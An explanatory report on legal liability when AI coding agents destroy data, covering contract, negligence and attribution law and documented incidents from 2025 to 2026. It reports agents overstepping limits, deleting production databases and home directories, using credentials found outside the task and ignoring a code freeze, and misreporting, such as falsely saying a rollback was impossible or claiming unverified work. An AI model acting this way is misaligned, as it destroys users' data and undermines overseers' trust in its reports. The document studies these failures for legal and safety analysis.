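# Who Bears Liability When a Coding Agent Destroys Data or Infrastructure

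## Who is involved when a coding agent destroys data, and what can they claim?

A coding agent is software in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model writes code and runs commands to reach a goal that a person has set. Programmers use coding agents to fix faults, change databases and release new versions of software. The access this requires also lets an agent delete a database or shut down a server, and some agents have done so when nobody asked them to. Liability is the legal duty to pay for such a loss. An agent cannot be liable under English law because it does not treat an AI system as a legal person, as the lawyer Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, and the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts in the United States to take the same view. The loss therefore falls on one or more of the people and companies around the agent, or stays with whoever lost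 the data.

In a hypothetical case, a small business pays $40 a month for a coding agent, which deletes the business's live database. The business loses $200,000, made up of $20,000 in restoration costs, $90,000 in revenue missed during the outage, and $90,000 owed to its own customers. One company provides the agent, another provides the model it uses, and a third hosts the database. A year's subscription costs $480, or about a quarter of one percent of the loss.

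### How a destructive command comes to run

The developer (here, the person or business that runs the coding agent, not the maker of the model) types a goal in ordinary language. The model returns text that includes a proposed command. Nothing happens to any file or server until the tool, the program that connects the model to the developer's systems, executes the command. The tool then sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step.

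Whether the tool stops for approval depends on its settings. *Run Modes*, the guide for Cursor, a widely used code editor with a built-in agent, describes three modes. In Allowlist mode, actions the developer has listed in advance run without a prompt. In Run Everything, all actions run automatically. Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026, runs listed commands immediately, runs others in a sandbox (a space with restricted access to files and the network) where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. Cursor warns that the classifier "can make mistakes". A separate safeguard prevents the agent from deleting files automatically, but Cursor describes it in terms of files, so it may not catch a web request to delete a database on a remote server. Cursor's cloud agents, which each run on a dedicated machine, never stop for approval.

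Anthropic, which makes both the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives users a similar choice. Its *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode, in which the agent stops before most edits, commands and network requests, and an auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion on cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. A third mode, bypass, skips nearly every check, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but it has been the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since 28 September 2026, according to the changelog in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*.

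These settings matter in court because they show who gave up which check. A developer who chose to run everything without approval prompts looks more careless than one who kept the vendor's default. If the developer kept the default, attention shifts to the vendor for choosing it.

A command sent to a host also needs a credential, a secret string that works like a password and is usually called a "token" or "key". Railway's *Public API* lists the kinds of token that the hosting company issues. An account token allows any action its owner can take, on any of the owner's resources. A workspace token gives access to everything in one workspace. A project token works in a single environment, so a token for a test copy cannot affect the production system, the live one that customers use. The host's servers check the token and carry out the request, and a valid token looks the same whether a person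 or an agent sends it. According to Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database, will "permanently delete the volume and all its data". The law firm Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes how an agent at PocketOS, a small software firm, found a key in a configuration file and deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

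### The parties and the contracts between them

Besides the developer, the parties include the tool vendor, which sells the coding agent; the model provider, which makes the AI model inside it; and the host, whose servers hold the data and execute the delete command. The developer's customers are also involved, though they may never have heard of the other companies.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology, sorts the participants in much the same way in its July 2026 legal statement on AI harms. Courts need not follow the statement, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted of the draft, but leading barristers wrote it and it is the fullest account of the English position. It starts from the view that contract will usually decide who pays, so the first question is who has a contract with whom.

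| Parties | Usual contract |
|---|---|
| Developer and tool vendor | Subscription terms |
| Developer and host | Hosting terms |
| Tool vendor and model provider | Terms for use of the model |
| Developer and its customers | The developer's own service terms |
| Developer and model provider | None, if another company sells the tool |
| Developer's customers and the tool vendor, model provider or host | None |

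Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or have it enforced against them. The business in the invented case can therefore bring a contract claim against the tool vendor and the host, but not against the model provider. It could also bring one against the model provider if it bought the agent directly from the company that makes the model, as users of Claude Code do, because the tool vendor and model provider would then be one company under one set of terms. Some developers open their own account with a model provider and connect it to another company's tool, which also creates a direct contract with the provider.

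The vendor has its own contract with the model maker, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* points out that such contracts are likely to divide liability between the two. The business cannot normally rely on that contract. The vendor will also have little reason to claim under it if the vendor's own terms already limit what it owes the business, because a party can pass on only a loss it has suffered.

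The customers have a contract only with the business, so a claim against anyone further up the supply chain has to rest on tort law, which imposes duties even between people who have no contract with each other. Having no contract with the vendor also helps the customers, because a limit on liability that the business accepted from the vendor does not ordinarily bind them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit makes this point about consumers and regulators.

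### What a claimant must show

A contract claim rests on a broken promise. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025), the claimant must prove that the parties had a contract; that the claimant did substantially everything the contract required of it, or had an excuse; that any conditions on the defendant's duty occurred; that the defendant failed to do what it had promised or did what it had agreed not to do; and that this breach was a substantial factor in causing harm. The claimant need not prove carelessness unless the promise was only to take care. The business with the deleted database may have trouble identifying a broken promise, because a vendor that never undertook to keep data safe has broken no term when the agent deletes it, unless the law implies one. Frankfurt Kurnit also expect vendors to make human oversight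 a condition of their agreements, and a business that let the agent run unattended may have failed to meet that condition. Contract suits a case like this one in that the claimant can recover purely financial loss, including lost profit. But Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) describes how suppliers commonly exclude liability for lost data and profits and cap what they owe at the fees paid.

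A negligence claim requires no contract. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The first of these presupposes a duty to take reasonable care towards the claimant, which English lawyers treat as a separate element. The UK taskforce thinks a careless user of AI, or the maker of a narrowly targeted application, is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the maker of a general-purpose model is much less exposed to claims over uses it could not foresee. According to the summary in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce also thinks that those who build or deploy an AI system are liable for harm it causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind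 were unforeseeable. A vendor would struggle to call deletion unforeseeable when its own documentation lists deletion among the actions its classifier should block. The greater obstacle is the type of loss, because negligence covers injury and damage to property, but the economic loss rule usually bars recovery of purely financial loss. Recovering much of the 200,000 dollars may therefore depend on whether a court regards a deleted database as damaged property.

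Under strict product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) defines it as liability of commercial sellers for injuries that their products cause. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. With a coding agent, the most likely allegation is a design defect, such as inadequate guardrails or no requirement for a person to approve high-stakes actions, when a safer design was feasible. A claimant could also allege that the seller failed to warn of known risks. The remedy covers death, personal injury and damage to property, but the details vary by country. In England it covers only private property and probably not pure software, so the business in the invented case would get nothing from it there. In the United States, courts have not settled whether software of this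 kind is a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

### Damages, indemnity and proof

Damages are the money a court orders a liable party to pay. Contract damages aim to put the injured party in as good a position as if the other side had performed, according to *Contracts* (2024), a model instruction that Massachusetts judges give juries. The 20,000-dollar cost of restoring the database is the easiest item to justify under that principle because it follows directly from the deletion.

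The other 180,000 dollars must pass a further test from the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). Losses that arise from the claimant's particular circumstances are "special" damages, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 351. Special Damages* (2025) allows them only if the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, of those circumstances when the parties made the contract. The loss need only have been a probable result of a breach, even if the defendant never expected to commit one. The business would argue that anyone who sells an agent for work on commercial software knows that an outage costs sales and upsets customers. The vendor would answer that it charges every subscriber the same 40 dollars, hobbyist or retailer, and learned nothing about this one's revenue or promises to customers. The rule is meant to protect a party in that position, which cannot price a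 risk without knowing its size. Courts also award lost profit rather than lost revenue, so they would subtract any costs the business avoided during the outage. The invented figure of 90,000 assumes that it avoided none.

An indemnity can also shift who bears the 90,000 dollars owed to customers. It is a promise by one party to cover another's loss or liability if a stated event happens. A vendor might promise to cover the business against claims arising from the agent's malfunction, or the business might promise to cover the vendor if a customer sues the vendor directly. Without an indemnity, defendants can still bring claims against each other. An expert in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. The customers can collect their 90,000 dollars only once, even if the business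 then recovers that amount from another party.

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must prove that each element is more likely true than not. North Carolina's instruction on lost profits, the UNC School of Government's *503.75 Breach of Contract*, calls this standard "the greater weight of the evidence". A defendant who blames the claimant must prove it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), a defendant in a negligence case must show that the claimant was also negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The court then reduces the damages by the claimant's percentage of responsibility. If a jury found the business 40 percent responsible, perhaps for leaving an account token where the agent could read it, an award of the full 200,000 dollars would fall to 120,000.

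Although AI models are opaque, some facts about a deletion may be easy to prove. The tool's logs may show which command ran, in which mode and with whose approval, and the host's records may show which token authorised it. These records may not explain why the model proposed the command. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts need not always look inside the system: if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for a coding agent, because a deletion can result from a bad proposal by the model, a missing check in the tool or a developer's instruction that called for it. Without the logs, a claimant may be unable to show which of these was the cause. Enyo Law advise parties to consider early whether audit logs and testing records exist and how to preserve them. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability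 for AI harms* notes that, under the general rule in England, whoever suffers a loss bears it if nobody was at fault and no contract shifts it. In the invented case, the small business would then bear the restoration bill, the lost revenue and whatever its own contracts oblige it to pay its customers.

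## What happened in the documented cases?

Most of what is publicly known about destructive coding agents comes from people who lost data and usually posted about it within a day or two. The evidence is better for the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, because the host, Railway, published its own account. It is also better for a group of deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, because OpenAI had tested the model for this kind of behaviour before release.

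### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the deletion of the company's production data to 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X.

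The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume that held the production database. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request containing the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, and PocketOS could no longer see the backups either. According to Crane, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

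The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. The newest backup PocketOS could access was three months old. Good Morning America reported that three months of reservations were missing, along with new customer sign-ups. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

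On 27 April Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had sent word that the data was recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. A recovery like this reduces a legal claim but doesn't end it. If the host in the invented case had returned the database after three days, the business would still have lost three days of sales and would owe its customers for that time.

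Railway's version is in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a company blog post by Abdelwahab. It confirms the command, the locally stored token and the immediate deletion, but differs from Crane's account on other details about the token and on the backups.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that narrower workspace and project tokens existed, and that PocketOS's token had account-wide access. But he conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane was therefore mistaken about environments and resources, but he was closer to the truth about operations. The tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, a system for outside apps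 that act on a user's behalf. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one confined to production, which PocketOS might have needed to manage its live domains, might not have. In a dispute over comparative fault, Railway could argue that PocketOS chose the broader token, and PocketOS could argue that Railway didn't make the choice clear.

According to both accounts, the deletion request was carried out with no further check or delay. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explained that automated scripts had always relied on the interface working this way. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay (a "soft delete") to the interface too.

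Crane relied on a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer. He did not say which copy the recovery came from. PocketOS could not find or restore either copy without Railway's help, and for about three days it ran its business as though the data no longer existed. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

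Whether Railway should have expected an agent to send such a request is a separate question. Abdelwahab said the agent took a "legacy" route that bypassed newer protections. Crane pointed out that on 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a connector that lets AI tools manage customers' systems. The agent did not use that connector, which Abdelwahab said uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Still, he acknowledged that agents had been building on Railway for some time and that they were stretching the assumptions behind its interface. A claimant would quote both statements to show that the deletion was foreseeable.

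Crane wrote that PocketOS was paying for the most capable model on sale and had put explicit safety rules in its project settings. He did not say which of Cursor's run modes was on, which a court would want to know. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### What OpenAI published before the July deletions

OpenAI makes the GPT-5.6 models and sells Codex, the coding agent in which many people use them, so it is both model provider and tool vendor. It opened a preview of the models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, together with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found.

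In one test of accidental data destruction, OpenAI gave each model a task in a workspace where testers had planted changes and data belonging to the user, then checked whether the model finished the task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. If the score is the share of trials without an overwrite, Sol failed in 17 of every 100 trials and GPT-5.5 in 12, an increase of about 40 percent. The test deliberately creates chances to overwrite data, so these figures do not estimate how often the models destroy data in ordinary work. On a combined measure that also required completing the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

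OpenAI called Sol's performance strong and the drop slight. But it also disclosed that it had deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution and had relied on training instead for GPT-5.6. A claimant could present this as the removal of a safeguard. OpenAI would answer that it replaced one safeguard with another and that the score barely fell.

In a second study, researchers took the openings of real coding sessions inside OpenAI, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulated environment, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol reached severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of Sol. OpenAI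 never observed severity 4, which covers conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI attributed the problem to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it. The effect could be stronger when the standing instructions told the model to be persistent. In one example, a user authorised the deletion of remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. In another example, the user had only asked Sol to keep a job going. When the job failed, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to a different machine to restart it. The PocketOS agent, which ran on another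 company's model, had found its token in a similar way.

The card advised users to supervise the model's work as a coding agent, particularly over long sessions. It also stressed that severe misbehaviour remained rare in absolute terms, and that results from OpenAI's own staff did not directly measure what outside customers would see. In litigation the card would help both sides, because it shows that OpenAI knew the model sometimes destroyed things outside the scope of a task and told the public so. The warning's legal weight may depend on whether a Codex customer would have seen it, since a long technical report is an unlikely place to look for operating instructions.

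### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

The first widely read complaint came the day after release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Matt Shumer, a technology investor, was using Codex in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra for a cleanup task on a Mac. A sub-agent, a second agent handling part of the task, misread the variable $HOME and ran a command to delete Shumer's entire home directory, where a Mac keeps a user's personal files. The command had removed most of them by the time Shumer stopped it. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Shumer acknowledged switching on full access, the setting that lets the agent run directly on the computer.

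Three days later Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian software developer, wrote that Sol had deleted an entire production database. In a screenshot Lemos posted, the agent stated that it had mistakenly run destructive integration tests, which check a whole system and may wipe its data first. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos was also using full access mode. Another user, Kudish, recovered from backups and asked OpenAI to tone the model down.

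Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead on Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had enabled full access and was running Codex without a sandbox or auto review, which checks risky commands and rejects them. The model would try to redefine $HOME to point to a temporary folder and then delete the real home directory, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

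The phrase "honest mistake" has little legal effect, because a negligence claim does not require intent to harm. The conditions Sottiaux listed matter more. The user had chosen full access, no sandbox and no auto review, and OpenAI could cite each choice as carelessness that contributed to the loss. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* also quotes Sottiaux as saying that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even with the protections off. That remark would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that anyone who picks full access has accepted the risk of losing a home directory.

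The explanation closely fits Shumer's case but not Lemos's, since tests that clear a live database's tables are unrelated to a misread home directory. OpenAI's system card had also warned of something somewhat different. It described a model that knowingly went beyond its instructions, whereas the $HOME deletions began with a technical error in a step the model had reason to take. The card made careless destruction foreseeable in general, but it did not identify this fault.

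Sottiaux promised to update the instructions Codex gives the model, steer more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the tool itself. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that a detailed post-mortem would follow within days. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August, its *GPT-5.6* (2026) noted that Codex customers were still using the July version of the model. Two weeks later Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relying on The Decoder, reported that Codex now verified the target of a deletion command before running it. If that report is right, the fix was a fairly ordinary check in the tool, in place about six weeks after the first complaint.

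OpenAI may also have had earlier notice from a thread on its own user forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. In it, one person described asking Codex, with an older model, to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. The agent instead began deleting the whole C: drive and removed about 700 gigabytes before the user noticed.

### Other deletions since 2025

The first case to draw wide attention involved Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosts what its customers build. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. By Lemkin's account on X, the agent deleted the production database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but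 he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised Lemkin a refund, and announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev lost the live setup of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, including two and a half years of students' submissions. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers according to a written description. Terraform's record of what existed was on an old computer, so the agent started creating duplicates. Grigorev asked it to remove them and then supplied the old record, which described the live system. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command on the live system. Amazon Web Services, the host, found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it in about a day. Grigorev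 later attributed the loss to relying too heavily on the agent. This case is harder for a claimant than PocketOS, because the user asked for a deletion and supplied the file that led the agent to the live system.

A developer's report from July 2026 resembles PocketOS more closely. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. The following month, Claude deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. An automatic safety feature had already switched the session to a lesser model, Opus 4.8, which may have contributed to the loss. If so, the vendor's decision was part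 of the cause, and the user could not have avoided it by picking a better model.

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, which involved rebuilding a testing environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the folder contained junctions, Windows pointers to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also wrecked the project's Git repository, which held the history of every file, and the developer had no remote copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy and leave the original alone. Cross also notes that nobody has independently verified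 the account.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude restored everything from earlier versions saved in Dropbox.

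| Case | Instruction given | Permission mode | Whose credential or access | Did a backup survive? | What the vendor or host did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Change nothing | Agent could write to the live database | Access built into Replit | Yes | Replit apologised, promised a refund and separated test from live databases |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Remove duplicate cloud resources | Agent ran Terraform itself | Grigorev's Amazon account | Yes, visible only to the host | Amazon restored the data |
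| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine staging task | Not stated | PocketOS's Railway token | Yes, but out of PocketOS's reach | Railway recovered the data and delayed deletions by 48 hours |
| Shumer, July 2026 | Clean up files | Full access, Ultra | Shumer's own Mac | None reported | OpenAI confirmed the fault and reportedly patched Codex |
| Lemos, July 2026 | Local testing | Full access | Lemos's own setup | None reported | OpenAI gave a general explanation that does not fit this case |
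| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Repair software, reportedly using only a copy | Not reported | Developer's own Windows machine | No | No known response |
| Baude, November 2026 | Renumber pages | Not disclosed | Baude's own files | Yes, in Dropbox | No known response |

In all seven cases, the agent used access that the user had granted or left within reach. To the host, such a request looks like a customer deleting their own data, which is partly why Railway first argued that its interface had worked as designed. The users' instructions varied much more. Lemkin and, reportedly, the stock-options developer had expressly forbidden what the agent did, while Grigorev had asked for something close to it. The permission mode, which strongly affects the user's share of the blame, is missing from three of the seven accounts.

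### How far to trust the agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane published the reply as a written confession and offered it as proof that the agent had knowingly ignored its safety rules. Baude's agent wrote that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". News reports led with these statements.

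An agent's apology for carelessness is weak evidence that it was careless. A language model answers a question about its own conduct as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation contains the command, the damage and an angry user asking for a reason, so an apology fits well whatever led the model to propose the command. The model cannot inspect the computation that produced the command.

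The agent's reply in the PocketOS case was also partly wrong. It quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", but deleting a database volume through Railway's interface is not a command in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. The agent had therefore not broken the rule as worded, although it had plainly acted against its spirit. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. OpenAI also caught Sol editing a research draft to claim that the model had computed and verified an equation when it had done neither.

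Records made before or during the deletion are more useful to a claimant than the model's apology afterwards. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI found that automated monitors detected misbehaviour substantially better when they could read this reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. It also found that Sol tended to spell out planned deletions in its reasoning. Even so, the reasoning is not a complete account of why the model acted, and the vendor may be the only party that holds it. It may also take many cases to reveal a pattern, as with the $HOME fault, which OpenAI identified by comparing several users' reports.

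An agent's confession has some use because it may repeat rules and commands that the parties can check against the logs. In the PocketOS case, Railway's post reproduces the command, which shows what the agent did without relying on its confession. No such evidence supports the agent's stated reasons or Crane's statement that the quoted rules were consistent with both Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions. Baude's case rests on the professor's account and the agent's apology. Cross notes that the model and interface Baude used remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent misread an instruction or the tool had a fault.

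A confession can also hurt the person who publishes it. The one Crane published shows that PocketOS was relying on written rules to restrain the agent, and Crane's post describes such rules as advisory and unable to enforce anything. Crane meant this as a criticism of Cursor, but a defendant could quote it to argue that PocketOS should have kept a powerful token out of the agent's reach.

### What the victims have obtained

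No lawsuit, settlement or payment of damages over any of these deletions is publicly known as of early December 2026. Crane wrote in April that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Two days later, after PocketOS had its data back, Crane proposed working with Railway to improve its tools. The only known offer of money is Replit's refund to Lemkin. In the invented case, even a full refund would cover almost none of the loss.

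Most of the victims got their data back. Railway and Amazon recovered it for two of them, while Lemkin used a rollback, Baude used Dropbox and Kudish used backups. No recovery is on record for Shumer or the stock-options developer. None of these deletions has yet led to a judgment on who must pay. Some victims may have settled privately, and others may have decided that a claim would cost more than it could bring in.

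## Is the agent's command legally the act of whoever ran it?

If the law treats a coding agent's delete request as the developer's own act, the host can defend against a claim by saying it followed its customer's instruction. The developer also can't excuse itself to its own customers by saying that something else deleted their records. Lawyers call the rule that assigns an act or a record to a person "attribution". American statutes from around 2000 generally assign a program's acts to the person who uses it. They don't settle who must pay for any damage, and a developer liable to outsiders for a deletion may still have a claim against the tool vendor.

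### The program as its user's tool

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for the states. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. UETA is meant to stop people from escaping a contract merely because it is electronic. The commissioners stressed that it is "NOT a general contracting statute", so ordinary law still decides what the parties owe each other.

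UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that people use to start an action or respond to an electronic record, at least partly "without review or action by an individual". A coding agent that runs every command without asking for approval fits this definition. So does one that sends its commands to a classifier for approval, because a classifier is not an individual. If the developer approves each command, the agent may no longer fit the definition, but the command is easier to attribute to the developer, who decided to run it.

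The name "electronic agent" is misleading, because the commissioners' official comment describes such a program as a tool. According to the comment, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. In 1999 the commissioners had in mind programs that followed preset instructions, such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts when stock runs low. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. In that passage they invited courts to recognise new kinds of electronic agent, but did not suggest that users of those agents should escape responsibility. The host would therefore have the better argument if a developer cited the passage to claim that a program that picks its own steps is no longer a mere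 tool.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment extends this to acts of the person's electronic agent. Anyone can prove the link by any means, including evidence that a security procedure worked, such as a host's log showing a valid token. The log creates no legal presumption, so the developer could try to show that an intruder had stolen the token. That argument is much weaker when the developer's own agent found and used the token, as the PocketOS agent did. The developer would have a stronger argument against attribution if an attacker had taken control of the agent by planting instructions in a file, because the request would then resemble a forgery.

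The comment to section 9 refers to "the person operating or programing the machine", which in a coding agent case could mean the developer who operates the agent or the tool vendor and model provider who built it. The commissioners' introduction points to the developer, since it describes the actions of such machines as binding "the user".

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in June 2000. The US Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* bars anyone from denying effect to a contract or record solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The proviso requires attribution but does not define it. A court in New York, which has not adopted UETA, would therefore have to find an attribution rule elsewhere.

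### Is a deletion a transaction?

UETA covers only records and signatures that relate to a "transaction", meaning actions between two or more persons in the conduct of business, commercial or governmental affairs. The act's comment excludes unilateral acts such as making a will. When an agent wipes the developer's own computer, no second person is involved, so the statute doesn't apply to the deletion of Shumer's home directory or the options developer's 48,000 files. The E-SIGN Act's definition, in *Title 15* of the US Code, also requires two or more persons.

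A delete request to a host is harder to classify. The host would argue that the request calls for a service under its contract with the developer, and that UETA's definition of an "automated transaction" covers performance of an existing contract. The developer would reply that nobody buys, sells or agrees to anything when a customer erases its own data. The host's reading seems better, because under UETA's comment the term covers all interactions between people for business purposes. The point appears to be untested.

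Whether UETA applies makes little practical difference. If it does, section 9 attributes the request to the developer, and if not, a court would apply the ordinary rules of attribution, which the commissioners meant section 9 to preserve. Even once the request is attributed, its effect depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. In the hypothetical case, UETA would establish at most that the business sent the delete request. It would not entitle anyone to any part of the $200,000. Contract and tort law would determine whether the host should have delayed the deletion or the vendor should have blocked the command.

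The statute matters more when an agent buys something. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing, because the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used them. Grigorev's agent created duplicate cloud resources before it destroyed the originals. A customer in the United States whose agent created such duplicates could expect to owe the host for them.

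### Can the developer undo the request as a mistake?

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the mistake, follow the other party's reasonable instructions to return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it. The typical case is a shopper who orders 1,000 items instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation screen.

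The rule would not help the business in the invented case, because the mistake came from its own program and the comment limits the right to errors that individuals make. Suppose an employee types the wrong volume ID into a request, and the host's server deletes the volume immediately, without giving the employee a chance to correct the error. The server is an electronic agent, so the employee has at least an arguable case under section 10. Oddly, there is no case if a coding agent supplies the same wrong ID. Even a successful claimant could only cancel the legal effect of the request. The host could then no longer rely on it as its customer's instruction, but the data would not be restored.

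Section 10 also applies when parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other does not, the party that followed it can cancel an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. A token does not qualify because it identifies the requester but does not detect mistakes. A hosting contract's requirement that the host confirm every deletion by email might qualify, and a developer could then invoke section 10 if the host skipped that step.

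Other laws on electronic mistakes have similar limits. The *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, a companion model statute for software and online information enacted only in Maryland and Virginia, protects consumers who make errors in their own messages, but a business that runs a coding agent is not a consumer. The United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts, in force in 18 countries in 2024, has a rule on input errors in article 14. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission that drafted the convention, describes the rule as covering a natural person's slip, such as a stray keystroke in an online order.

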